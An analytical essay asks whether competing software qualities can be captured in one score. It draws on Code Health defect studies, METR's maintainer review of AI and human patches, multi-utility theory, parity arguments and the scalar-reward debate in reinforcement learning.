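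Parnas made what he called a design error even in this small program. He specified that the Circular Shifter would list the shifts in a particular order. That ruled out a version that produced them in alphabetical order from the start, which would have made the Alphabetizer unnecessary.

A better argument for the slogan is that a team can wait. The threshold of 0.3 applies if the team must choose a design now and keep it. Suppose instead that the team builds the step-based design, learns later whether the storage will change, and can then convert the program to the information-hiding design in 5 days. Waiting adds 5p days of work on average, while building the information-hiding design now adds 3 days. Waiting therefore takes less work on average when p is below 0.6, which is twice the earlier threshold.

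The same reasoning applies to large, existing programs. In *The Business Value Of Options In Software Products Projects And Processes*, Sullivan asks whether a company should spend $1.6 million to restructure a system when future demands are uncertain. The usual rule in finance is to go ahead if the expected savings, adjusted for time, exceed the cost. Suppose the savings will be either $4 million or nothing, with equal chances. Restructuring now gains $400,000 on average, so the rule favours it. But if the company can first find out what the savings will be, it will restructure only if they will be $4 million. It then gains $2.4 million half the time, or $1.2 million on average, so waiting is better unless the delay costs more than $800,000.

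Delay can be expensive, though. Cai and Sullivan describe two engineers at a small company that earned its revenue by adding features to a tool for one large customer. The engineers believed the tool's design was slowing them down and proposed to restructure it. Management refused because restructuring would interrupt the flow of paid features and nobody could say how much it would save. Cai and Sullivan thought the company might have lost a lot by refusing. But without an estimate of the savings, it is hard to show that management was wrong.

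Uncertainty can therefore be a reason to build in flexibility or a reason to wait. Kent Beck's *Profiting From (Some) Failure* describes software structure as a set of options that cost money to create and again to use. Beck also created Extreme Programming, so the two positions are closer than the slogan suggests. A reader of his post asked whether programmers should invest more in design when they are less certain about the future. Baldwin and Clark's formula implies that they should, because a higher σ_i makes the ability to replace a module more valuable. But a team that is unsure whether it will ever want to replace the module, and expects to find out soon, has a reason to delay the investment.

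The slogan is also more convincing against some preparations than others. A programmer who writes packed, unpacked and disk storage in advance has built at least two methods that the client may never use. Parnas's Line Storage needs only one method. It hides the choice behind a few functions, which takes less work than building the alternatives and also helps with storage changes that nobody anticipated. Parnas reported a similar benefit from a program that translated a small programming language. He had not planned to support different kinds of translator, but the same division into modules worked for a compiler and several kinds of interpreter, and many of the routines needed only slight changes.

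How long a team should wait depends mainly on how much work it would take to restructure later. If the KWIC program took 2 days to convert instead of 5, building the flexible design in advance would never be worth 3 days. If conversion took 10 days or more, the threshold would return to 0.3. Coding agents may reduce this work, but Borg and colleagues found that they sometimes break the programs they reorganise, so a team that plans to restructure later also needs tests that catch such mistakes.

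## The case for a general quality score

The cases so far show that rankings can reverse and qualities can conflict, but not how often. A sceptic could say that good qualities usually come together in ordinary company software, where clear code has fewer defects and takes less time to change than messy code. If so, a single score could rank most programs well enough.

The main evidence for this view comes from *Code Red* (Tornhill and Borg, 2022), which compared the Code Health scores of files in 39 commercial codebases with records of defects and development time. The same measure later predicted how often language models break a program while reorganising it.

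### How Code Health scores a file

CodeScene's tool searches each source file for *code smells*, which are patterns that tend to make code hard to follow, such as deeply nested conditions, duplicated logic and a single class that does nearly everything. For Python, the tool looks for 25 smells, according to Borg and colleagues, and combines the number and severity of those it finds into a score from 1 to 10, where 10 is best. The exact formula is proprietary.

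The tool also sorts files into three categories by score. In 2022, files scoring 8 or more were "healthy", those below 4 were "alert", and those in between were "warning". CodeScene's staff chose these cutoffs using code examples they had scored by hand. The company has since raised the cutoff for healthy code to 9.

The score depends only on the source code, so it gives a context-free ranking, though one that might still be right in most contexts.

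### Fewer defects and faster changes

Tornhill and Borg had data on 30,737 files in 14 programming languages, covering six to twelve months of work. The companies recorded their tasks, called issues, in a program named Jira. The time for an issue ran from when a developer marked it as in progress to the last related code change. The times in the table are converted from minutes to 24-hour days.

| Category | Files | Defects per file | Average time per issue (days) | Longest issue per file, on average (days) |
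|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 27,352 | 0.25 | 5.4 | 10.5 |
| Warning | 3,035 | 0.94 | 9.7 | 23.6 |
| Alert | 350 | 3.70 | 12.2 | 90.2 |

Alert files had about 15 times as many defects as healthy files. Issues took 124 per cent longer in alert files than in healthy ones, and 78 per cent longer in warning files. Healthy files did better on all three measures, so these averages show no trade-off. CodeScene's *Business impact of code quality* (2022), a white paper based on the study, has a section headed "Speed + Quality — you can have it all".

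"Speed" there means how fast programmers work. Tornhill and Borg did not measure how fast the programs ran or how much memory they used, so their results provide no evidence about the conflict between Muratori and Martin. The qualities that rose together all concern maintenance.

Both researchers have had a commercial connection to the score. Tornhill founded CodeScene and is the main developer of Code Health. Borg worked at a research institute and Lund University in 2022 and later led CodeScene's research. All 39 codebases belonged to users of CodeScene's tool, and the researchers said confidentiality prevented them from disclosing how they selected the codebases. They published the anonymised data, so others can check the calculations but not the selection.

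### What the averages leave open

The files in the three categories do different jobs. A file that calculates taxes under fifty sets of rules may score badly and contain many defects because the rules are complicated, and a better programmer might not have improved it much.

Comparing programs that do the same job avoids this problem. *Increasing, not Diminishing* (Borg, Pruvost and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Sjøberg and colleagues hired six developers to work on four Java systems with equivalent functions. Sjøberg and colleagues found that the 12 code smells they studied had only limited effects on effort, and advised teams to concentrate on limiting the amount of code. Soh and colleagues later divided the same work into smaller activities and found that smells did more harm than file size when developers edited or navigated the code.

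Size could also explain much of the difference in defects, because Tornhill and Borg counted defects per file, not per line. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) reports that in another collection of projects, the median file had 2,146 lines in the lowest category and 128 in the highest, a ratio of about 17. If the commercial files differed as much, and every line were equally likely to contain a defect, size alone could account for a fifteenfold difference. Earlier studies of the link between code metrics and maintenance had contradicted each other, so Ahmad, Chowdhury and Holmes (2024) examined how decisions such as whether to adjust for size affect the measured link.

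Tornhill and Borg checked whether size explained the time spent on issues. The correlation between lines added and resolution time was only 0.13, compared with −0.58 for Code Health. But they reported no similar check for defects.

Tornhill and Borg acknowledge that causation may also run the other way, with many defects making a file messy, perhaps through a series of hurried repairs. A file that developers change often will also collect more recorded issues, and the one that takes longest out of forty is likely to take longer than the one that takes longest out of four, even if the code doesn't slow the work.

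The timing of changes provides better evidence that quality affects productivity. Cheng, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2022) followed developers at Google and found that when developers rated their code more highly, they tended to rate their productivity more highly afterwards. The study did not find the reverse pattern. Both ratings are the developers' impressions, but this study did not depend on CodeScene's score or customers.

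### Testing the score against people

In *Ghost Echoes Revealed*, Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill (2024) tested several automatic scores against professional developers' ratings of the maintainability of 304 Java files. An independent group had already collected these ratings, from at least three people per file. Borg and colleagues treated the majority opinion as correct, and by that standard 78 per cent of the files were maintainable.

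Each score's accuracy was measured by the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen maintainable file above a randomly chosen unmaintainable one, with ties counting as half. Code Health reached 0.95, so it appears to order 95 in 100 such pairs correctly. The average human expert reached 0.83.

But the figure of 95 pairs in 100 applies only to pairs with one file from each group, which make up about 34 per cent of all possible pairs (2 × 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.34). In another 61 per cent, both files are maintainable, and the AUC gives no information about which is better. The test also covered only one language and one quality, and did not check whether the ratings would change for another team or purpose.

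Counting lines of code also reached 0.95. A rule that accepted any file of up to 275 lines was nearly as good as Code Health at finding the unmaintainable files. The main maintainability rating in SonarQube, a widely used analysis tool, is more elaborate but reached only 0.60, partly because it gave very small files poor ratings for minor breaches of convention.

The developers agreed less with each other than the high scores suggest. They disagreed substantially about 17 per cent of the files, and the average expert matched the consensus only 70 per cent of the time. A score can therefore predict the majority opinion better than an individual expert does and still be wrong for a team that disagrees with the majority.

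### Testing the score on more projects

*Increasing, not Diminishing* combined the *Code Red* data with data from 40 other commercial projects, for a total of 46,211 files. The score explained only 3 to 4 per cent of the variation in defects and less than 1 per cent of the variation in development time. The development time result is hard to reconcile with the correlation of −0.58 in *Code Red*, which would mean that the score explained about a third of the variation.

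Alert files average fifteen times as many defects as healthy files, so the score identifies some of the worst files. It still predicts defects weakly because alert files are so rare and most defects are elsewhere. In the *Code Red* data, alert files were about 1 per cent of the files and had 12 per cent of the defects, while healthy files had about 62 per cent of the defects.

Borg and colleagues fitted a cubic curve to the combined data. Defects fell as the score rose from 1 to 5, stayed level between 5 and 8, and fell again above 8. They concluded that improving good code brings increasing returns, which would be a strong argument for ranking high-scoring code precisely. The shape of the curve is weak evidence for that conclusion, because any cubic that is flat in the middle becomes steeper towards both ends. They also had no data on file size and said that including it would probably have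 explained more of the variation.

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues adjusted for size in their study of AI code review, in which three language models reviewed and repaired 465 changes written by coding agents. They registered their main analysis before they had the complete results. Among changes of similar length, the models used 3.5 to 6.1 per cent fewer tokens for each extra point of Code Health. When the researchers also adjusted for file size, none of the three models showed a clear association. They argue that the score is still meaningful, because large files often result from the poor design choices that it penalises. But a line count would have predicted token use about as well.

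How much harm low-scoring code does also depends on who changes it. According to *U Owns the Code That Changes and How Marginal Owners Resolve Issues* (2023), developers who had contributed little to a file were slower to resolve issues in it when its quality was low. A low-quality file therefore does less harm in a project where its original programmer makes all the changes than in one where newcomers make them.

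### How many conflicts a correlation leaves

Even when two qualities are strongly correlated, there are many pairs of programs in which each program is better on one quality. If the qualities follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the probability of this for a randomly chosen pair is arccos(r)/π.

| Correlation between the qualities | Pairs in conflict |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 44% |
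| 0.58 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 5% |

Explaining 3 to 4 per cent of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2. If Code Health measures clarity and a low defect count measures reliability, the formula implies that 44 per cent of pairs conflict. The true share was probably much lower, because at least three quarters of the files had no recorded defects. Two such files tie on reliability, so the clearer one dominates. Qualities can therefore conflict less often than their correlation suggests, though records covering several years would break some of these ties.

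### Practices that help one goal or several

If good qualities always came together, the same working practices should improve all of them. MacCormack, Kemerer and colleagues (2003), in *Trade-offs between Productivity and Quality in Selecting Software Development Practices*, tested this on 29 projects at Hewlett-Packard and Agilent, which Hewlett-Packard spun off during the study. They asked project managers about eight practices and two results, productivity (new lines of code per person per day) and defect rate (defects reported by customers per month per million new lines in the first year).

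The table gives the estimated effects from their two final models. Before any of these changes, a typical application project has 35.6 defects and a productivity of 18.1 lines.

| Practice | Defect rate | Productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Showing customers a prototype with 20% of the functions, not 40% | 9.6 lower | 8.4 higher |
| Testing code whenever a programmer adds it to the project | 12.6 lower | No clear effect |
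| Reviewing designs | 19.7 lower | No clear effect |
| Building the whole system every day | No clear effect | 16.9 higher |

Of the practices MacCormack and colleagues studied, only early prototyping was associated with both higher productivity and fewer defects, and they called it "uniformly good." They otherwise advised teams to decide what the software most needs to achieve before choosing how to develop it, because projects aiming for productivity would need different practices from projects aiming for few defects.

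The data support this advice better than they support a conflict between the two goals. No practice clearly improved one result and worsened the other. The closest was design review, whose correlation with productivity was −0.23, too small to distinguish from chance in so few projects. A manager could adopt all four practices, and would need to choose among them mainly if time or money were short.

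The estimates are also rough. The three reductions in the defect rate add up to more than the typical project's rate of 35.6, so applying all three would leave it with fewer than zero defects. The researchers called the productivity measure imperfect because counting lines makes a team that solves a problem in half as much code look half as productive.

### Which patches maintainers accept

METR's study of project maintainers comes closer to testing whether people agree about individual programs. The maintainers reviewed *patches*, or proposed changes to a project's code, for 95 issues in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. AI had written 296 of the patches, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's automated grader and 31 had failed. Humans had written the other 47, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers were not told who or what had written each patch.

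The maintainers accepted 32 of the 47 human patches, or 68 per cent. METR used this rate as the baseline for the agents. If maintainers accepted 34 per cent of an agent's patches, its adjusted score was 34/68, or 50 per cent. On this scale, agents scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The baseline is uncertain, since a sample of 47 is compatible with a true acceptance rate from about 54 to 80 per cent, and METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty.

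The maintainer gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not solve the reported problem, and some damaged another part of the program. Others had poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's standards.

People in very different contexts would agree about the first two kinds of failure. A patch that does not fix the problem is useless to everyone who needs the fix, whatever its style. They might disagree about project standards, because code that breaks scikit-learn's conventions might follow pytest's. Wordy code falls somewhere in between, since few readers want it but some object more than others.

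The rejected human patches show that judgements can be unstable when a patch is nearly good enough. Somebody had once accepted all 15, and the code had not changed since. The maintainers in the study worked without the projects' usual automated checks and looked at old issues, which may explain some of the rejections. But they judged the human patches to be, on average, about 90 per cent of the way to acceptable, and METR concluded that personal judgement plays a part in the final decision.

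METR's design cannot separate the project's effect from the reviewer's. Scikit-learn had two maintainers in the study, but each reviewed a different random share of its patches, and no maintainer reviewed patches for another project. A better test of the claim about context would give the same working patches to several maintainers from several projects.

The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Companies have since released much stronger models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the agents' scores are an outdated guide to what AI can do. The low acceptance rate for human patches does not depend on the age of the models.

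### How much of the ranking survives

The automated grader was much better at identifying bad patches than good ones. When METR had maintainers check 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, they found a valid patch for only one issue. A failing result was therefore nearly always right on this sample, though OpenAI's warning about overly strict tests suggests that this won't hold for every benchmark. Maintainers rejected many of the patches that passed, so a passing result was much less reliable.

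Code Health seems to have the same strength. Alert files were worse on average for defects, development time and predictability, and few contexts would make those disadvantages welcome. Some companies scramble their code before release to make copying harder, but their own programmers keep a readable version. More often the disadvantages don't matter, as with a program that someone runs once and discards. A team will therefore rarely regret rejecting an alert file when a cleaner one does the same job, unless the alert file is faster or has some other advantage that the score leaves out.

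This rule leaves most comparisons undecided. Someone who trusts only the differences between the three categories can rank the two files in about 20 per cent of the *Code Red* pairs. In nearly all the other pairs, both files are healthy.

In the combined data from 79 projects, at least half the files had the maximum Code Health score of 10, so the score doesn't distinguish between them. To choose between two of these files, a client would have to consider something else, such as their speed, memory use or the changes planned for next year.

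## Whether a single number can represent competing qualities

A better formula might distinguish among the files that share Code Health's top score. Whether any formula could capture every comparison between programs with competing qualities is a mathematical question whose answer depends on what it means for a number to represent a comparison.

### Two meanings of "represent"

Economists have studied the same problem for people's preferences. They call a function that assigns a number to each option a *utility function*. In the strict sense, a utility function u represents an ordering if, for every pair of programs a and b,

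u(a) ≥ u(b) exactly when a is at least as good as b.

No function can do this for an ordering with even one incomparable pair. The proof is short.

1. Suppose that such a function u exists. Take two incomparable programs, such as A, with scores of 9 for speed and 1 for clarity, and B, with 1 and 9.
2. Since u(A) and u(B) are real numbers, either u(A) ≥ u(B) or u(B) ≥ u(A).
3. If u(A) ≥ u(B), then A is at least as good as B. If u(B) ≥ u(A), then B is at least as good as A. Either way the programs are comparable, which contradicts the first step.

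Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon (2015), in *Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders*, call it obvious that only a total order can have a utility function in this sense. A better formula or more accurate measurements would not change this.

One number can easily store two scores, but the difficulty is in ordering the numbers. Writing speed and clarity as consecutive digits gives 91 for A (9, 1), 19 for B (1, 9), 44 for C (4, 4) and 33 for D (3, 3), and anyone can read both scores back. But sorting these numbers from highest to lowest ranks the programs A, C, D, B because the speed digit comes first.

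In the weaker sense, u only has to respect the ordering. If a is better than b, then u(a) > u(b), and if they are equally good, then u(a) = u(b). Incomparable programs can have any numbers. Gorno and Monteiro (2025) prove in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* that a countable set of options always has such a function unless the comparisons run in a circle among options that are not all equally good. Dominance has no such circles. Programs are finite texts, so there are countably many of them, and some function therefore respects dominance among all possible programs.

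Usually many functions are consistent with dominance. Adding speed and clarity gives A and B 10 each, C 8 and D 6. Counting speed twice gives A 19, B 11, C 12 and D 9. Both functions place C above D, as dominance requires, but the first places B above C and the second places C above B. Each function also orders or ties all five incomparable pairs, and a person who sees only the numbers can't tell which results come from the programs and which from the choice of function.

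A function of this kind is still useful for choosing a program, because no program in the collection can dominate the one with the highest number. Gorno and Monteiro also show that, for any given collection, some such function gives the highest number to all the undominated programs and no others. For the four programs, it could give 1 to A, B and C and 0 to D. But the function may have to change when the collection does. Suppose somebody makes A slightly faster, producing A+ with scores (10, 1). The Pareto front is now A+, B and C. A function that gives only these three the highest number must put A below B, but the earlier function gave A and B the same number, so no single function works for both collections.

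### Using a set of functions

Several functions together can represent an incomplete ordering exactly. We count *a* as at least as good as *b* only when every function assigns *a* at least as high a number as *b*. This is a *multi-utility representation*. For dominance, the attribute scores already provide one. A scores higher on speed and B scores higher on clarity, so neither counts as at least as good as the other.

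According to Alcantud and colleagues, Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, proved that every ordering has such a set. The ordering only has to be consistent, in the sense that if a is at least as good as b, and b is at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c. (Every option must also be at least as good as itself.)

One way to build the set without attribute scores is to define, for each program z, a function that gives 1 to every program at least as good as z and 0 to the rest. The four programs then need four functions, one per column.

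| Program | At least as good as A | At least as good as B | At least as good as C | At least as good as D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

C's number is at least as high as D's in every column. In each of the other five pairs, each program has a 1 somewhere the other has a 0, so the two remain incomparable.

Much of the theory concerns *lotteries*, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. A program whose running time depends on unpredictable input is a lottery in this sense. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory of utility that did not assume that a person can compare any two alternatives. (One of his theorems was false as stated. Aumann's 1964 correction showed that it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the order, as happens when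 people compare programs on their average scores for a few attributes.)

Aumann looked for a single function that respects the incomplete order. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, explains that maximising such a function always leads to an undominated option, but nobody can tell from the function which options the person was unable to rank.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok avoided this loss in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2001) by using a set of functions. They proved that a suitable set exists if the comparisons meet two standard conditions, besides the consistency already required. The first, *independence*, requires that if lottery p is at least as good as q, then a gamble between p and any third option is at least as good as a gamble between q and that option with the same odds. The second, *continuity*, rules out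 sudden reversals when probabilities change by vanishingly small amounts. Neither condition requires every pair to be comparable.

Prechelt's telephone-number programs show how a set of utility functions can help a client choose. Suppose the client needs an answer within 10 seconds, gains nothing from a faster one, and otherwise cares about memory and length. Of the nine programs in the earlier table, five are fast enough, and three of those are undominated on memory and length: C++ II (3,448 kilobytes and 221 lines), Python I (13,632 and 60) and Python II (17,320 and 42). Let r be the number of extra kilobytes the client would accept to save one line. Each value of r defines a utility function, −(memory + r × lines), and a program that maximizes it is best for that value of r.

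| Kilobytes the client would give up per line | Best program |
|---|---|
| Less than 63 | C++ II |
| 63 to 205 | Python I |
| More than 205 | Python II |

A client who knows only that r is between 80 and 150 should choose Python I, because it is the best of the three at every rate in that range. If the range is 40 to 100, Python I is better than Python II throughout, but C++ II is better than Python I below 63 and worse above it. The client can then rule out Python II but cannot rank the other two.

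### What weighted sums miss

All three of these programs were best at some exchange rate, so a weighted sum could have selected any of them. This is not true of every undominated program. Among A, B and C, a weighted sum with weight w on speed and 1 − w on clarity gives these totals:

- A: 9w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 8w
- B: 1w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 8w
- C: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4

The totals for A and B always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. C therefore never comes first, whatever the weights, even though neither A nor B dominates it and a client who wanted to avoid both very slow and very obscure code might well prefer it.

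Other ways of combining the scores do select C.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed plus clarity | 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Lower of the two scores | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Speed times clarity | 9 | 9 | 16 | 9 |

Scoring each program by its worst attribute also has a flaw, because a program with scores (4, 9) dominates C but gets the same 4. Adding a hundredth of the sum of the scores fixes this, giving 4.13 for the new program, 4.08 for C, and 1.10 for A and B. The repaired rule produces a single number, respects dominance, and still selects C over A and B. Overlooking C is therefore a fault of weighted sums, not of every *scalarisation* (rule for turning several scores into one number).

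Even a weighted sum can select C if somebody changes the scale first. Ranking by the product of two scores gives the same order as ranking by the sum of their logarithms. On the original scale, raising clarity from 1 to 2 is worth as much as raising it from 8 to 9. On the logarithmic scale, the first improvement is worth about six times as much as the second. If the scores are reviewers' ratings out of ten, nobody has a good reason to think the original spacing is right.

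C loses under a weighted sum because a half-and-half mixture of A and B averages 5 on both attributes, which beats C on each. Under the conditions in Evren's theorem, if a collection contains every mixture of its members, maximising each function in a suitable set separately finds exactly the undominated options. If the collection lacks mixtures, as a list of four programs does, the method finds only options that are undominated by mixtures as well as by other members.

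Whether C's loss matters depends on whether the client can use a mixture of A and B. Choosing between them by coin toss gives an average score of (5, 5), but the team still ends up with a program that scores 1 on one of the two qualities. A service could average out the speed by sending half its requests to each program, but its programmers would then have to maintain both, one of them very obscure.

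Evren describes another method from economics textbooks, which is to maximise one quantity while holding the others at chosen levels. For instance, the fastest program with a clarity of at least 4 is C. Clients use this method when they set limits on time and memory and then ask for the shortest program. Many people probably find a limit easier to state than a weight.

### Letting the number depend on context

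An evaluator could accept that no f(p) is right everywhere and use a score f(p, c) that also depends on the context c. For the two running times, f would be the speed at a particular number of items, and the ranking would correctly reverse at about 440 items. This fully resolves the context part of the claim, but somebody has to describe the context before each comparison, so a public league table of programs would need a separate ranking for every kind of client.

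Averaging over likely contexts would bring back a single ranking. If P(c) is the probability of context c, the averaged score is

F(p) = sum over all c of P(c) × f(p, c).

Suppose two programs, P and Q, have these scores in two equally likely contexts.

| Program | First context | Second context | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Q | 5 | 5 | 5 |

P wins on average. But if the evaluator in the second context had marked out of 20 instead of 10, P would have scored 6 there and Q 10. Q would then win, with an average of 7.5 to P's 7, although the order within each context is unchanged. Averaging therefore requires a common unit across contexts as well as a ranking within each.

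It also needs probabilities. On the original scale, P is ahead only if the first context has a probability above 0.4. If an evaluator can say only that the probability is between 0.3 and 0.6, P has the higher average for some values in that range and Q for others, so P and Q are incomparable until more evidence narrows the range.

When these numbers are available, an average suits people who must choose once for everybody, such as the developers of a password-hashing library choosing its default settings. Tippe and Berner found that many projects use such defaults unchanged. An average works less well for a client whose context is known. Using P in the first context and Q in the second gives an average score of 6.5, one point more than using P in both. A hospital and a games studio would also assign different probabilities to the contexts and compute different averages, so the averaged ranking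 still depends on whose expected contexts it describes.

Neither method helps when two programs are incomparable within one context. To calculate f(A, c) and f(B, c), someone must first decide how A and B compare in context c. If they are incomparable there, the impossibility proof applies to that context's scores, and averaging those scores with others can't remove the problem.

*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) distinguishes incomplete beliefs from incomplete tastes, and a client may have either or both. A client who doesn't know whether the storage format will change has incomplete beliefs, which asking about the client's plans can fill in. A client who hasn't settled how much clarity to give up for speed has incomplete tastes. Assigning a definite probability to each outcome would complete the client's beliefs but wouldn't determine how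 to trade clarity against speed.

### Money as the common unit

Money is the obvious candidate for a common unit. The calculation for Muratori's lookup table used it to compare reading time with machine time. A company that pays for both can make this comparison without relying on anyone's taste, so some apparent trade-offs disappear once all the costs are counted.

The calculation was less justified in valuing a user's waiting time at a programmer's hourly rate, because nobody pays that price. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier researchers who found it hard to put a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. Users could be asked what they would pay to avoid the wait, but a rich user may offer more than a poor one to avoid the same delay, so adding up the offers gives the rich user's time more weight. Whether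 it should have more weight is a moral and commercial question that can't be answered from the prices.

People may also be unable to give an exact price. Suppose a website has 1,000 accounts and its operator is certain that a thief will copy its files. In Tippe and Berner's simulation, the larger Argon2 setting protected about 12 more accounts in every 100 than the smaller one, so it would protect about 120 more here. The operator is sure that protecting an account is worth between $1 and $100, but can't be more precise.

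| Extra cost of the larger setting | Cost per account protected | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | $0.50 | The larger setting is better |
| $600 | $5 | No verdict |
| $60,000 | $500 | The smaller setting is better |

The costs are invented. Prices settle the first and last cases but not the middle one, where the operator is in the same position as the client with a range of exchange rates.

The operator could adopt a price of $20 per account as a policy and apply it to every decision. This would stop the company from paying $50 to protect an account on one site while refusing to pay $10 on another. The company could then rank any two programs, but the ranking would depend on its choice of price. Another company could adopt $3 on the same evidence without making a mistake.

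### Whether some programs are really incomparable

Dominance leaves pairs incomparable because it does not weigh one attribute against another. People do weigh them, and perhaps a thoughtful person with all the facts would always conclude that one program is better overall or that both are equally good. The main philosophical argument against this possibility is the *small-improvement argument*.

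Suppose an experienced reviewer knows everything relevant about a client and judges that neither C++ II nor Python I is better overall. Someone then reduces the memory use of C++ II by 10 kilobytes and changes nothing else. The new version is clearly better than the old one, if only slightly. If the old version had been exactly as good as Python I, the new one would have to be better than Python I. But the reviewer will probably still judge that neither is better, since 10 kilobytes is tiny compared with a difference of 10,184 kilobytes and 161 lines. So the original programs were not equally good, and two programs must be able to compare in some way other than better, worse or equal.

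Philosophers disagree about how two items are related when neither is better and they aren't equally good. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argues that such items are comparable but stand in a fourth relation, being *on a par*. Her best-known example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart was more creative than a very bad painter. Imagine a series of painters, each slightly more creative than the last, leading from the bad one up to Michelangelo. Chang finds it implausible that one small step could make a comparable pair incomparable, so she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too.

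Critics can reply that arguments by tiny steps are unreliable. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. John Broome's *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997) develops an alternative on which "better than" is vague, much as "heap" is. It is then neither definitely true nor definitely false that Python I is better than C++ II, and people could make the phrase "better than" precise in several acceptable ways.

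A third possibility is that one program is better, or the two are exactly equal, but the reviewer doesn't know which. The small-improvement argument doesn't rule this out, because a reviewer whose estimate could be wrong by thousands of kilobytes will be no more certain after a ten-kilobyte change.

| Reading | How the two programs compare | Can one number per program represent this exactly? |
|---|---|---|
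| Incomparability | Neither is at least as good as the other | No |
| Parity | They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal | No |
| Vagueness | There is no definite answer, though each precise standard gives one | Each standard has its own number, and none is uniquely right |
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but the reviewer doesn't know which | Yes, but nobody knows the numbers |

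The proof covers parity because one real number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another, and none of these relations corresponds to being on a par. A set of utility functions can represent vagueness well. Each exchange rate between 40 and 100 kilobytes per line would be one acceptable way to make "better" precise, and one program would be definitely better than another only if it were better at every rate in the range.

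Ignorance is the only explanation for reviewers' failure to rank two programs that implies further investigation should eventually produce a verdict. An experimenter could test this explanation by giving reviewers more and more time with both programs and recording whether their verdicts converge. Maintainers in METR's study rejected 15 of 47 human patches that their projects had once accepted. Ignorance could explain this, but so could vagueness, different standards, or inconsistency.

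People always choose something in the end, but this is weak evidence that they had a preference. A team that has to ship on Friday will ship one of two programs even if it can't decide which is better. Dubra and colleagues observe that allowing for indecision seems natural if one starts from a person's preferences instead of defining preference by choice. Evren lists some randomness in people's choices as a known effect of indecision, and a researcher who saw only one such choice would mistake it for a preference.

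There is also a practical argument for completing the ordering. Suppose a team replaces A+, with scores (10, 1), with B, which is not worse than A+, and later replaces B with A, which is not worse than B. After two rewrites, the team has a program that is slower than the one it started with and no clearer. A single score that respected dominance would have prevented this, because A would score lower than A+, so at least one of the two replacements would have lowered the score. But the team could also protect itself by refusing any program that is worse than one it has already given up. It would have to remember or record those programs, but it wouldn't have to decide whether A is better than B.

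### The dispute over scalar rewards

A version of this argument in reinforcement learning is Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, quoted in Interconnects' *Reward is not enough*: everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further by proposing that maximising reward could be enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. They thought a scalar reward was flexible enough for this because it can represent weighted combinations of several objectives.

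Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022) that some aspects of intelligence need several separate rewards, though they accepted that scalar rewards can produce intelligent behaviour in particular cases. They also thought that relying on one number was too risky for systems meant to act on human values. In the Interconnects post, the author doubts that anyone could find a suitable reward function for an individual, or that companies should act on their guesses about it, but doesn't deny that one exists.

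These positions conflict less than the titles suggest, because "enough" can mean enough to produce ability or enough to capture what people want. An agent that learned to maximise a weighted sum of speed and clarity could become an excellent programmer, but it would have no reason to write C instead of A or B, even for a client who preferred C.

Abel and colleagues proved a limit on *Markov* rewards, which depend on the current situation and action but not on what happened earlier. This limit is easy to confuse with the impossibility proof. A designer specifies a task by listing acceptable ways of behaving, or by giving a partial order of behaviours or of sequences of events. A reward succeeds if its totals agree with every comparison the designer stated. For each kind of task, they found cases where no Markov reward succeeds.

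An invented example with the same structure as one of theirs shows why. An agent writes two files for a client who will accept tabs in both or spaces in both, but not one of each. The agent receives a reward r₁ for the first file and r₂ for the second, and each reward depends only on that file.

- The two acceptable results earn r₁(tabs) + r₂(tabs) and r₁(spaces) + r₂(spaces).
- The two unacceptable results earn r₁(tabs) + r₂(spaces) and r₁(spaces) + r₂(tabs).

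Both lines contain the same four numbers, so the two acceptable results have the same combined total as the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable results therefore can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones.

All the programs in this example can be compared. The client regards both consistent results as equally good and both mixed results as equally bad, which is a total order. A reward given after the second file, 1 for a consistent pair and 0 for a mixed pair, would represent this order perfectly. It is ruled out only because the reward for the second file can't depend on the first. Letting the reward depend on more information would not help with A and B, which are incomparable, because any two numbers are either equal or ordered.

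The test that Abel and colleagues used is also closer to the weaker meaning of "represent". If a designer states only that C is better than D, a reward passes as long as C earns more than D. It can also rank pairs that the designer never compared, in any order.

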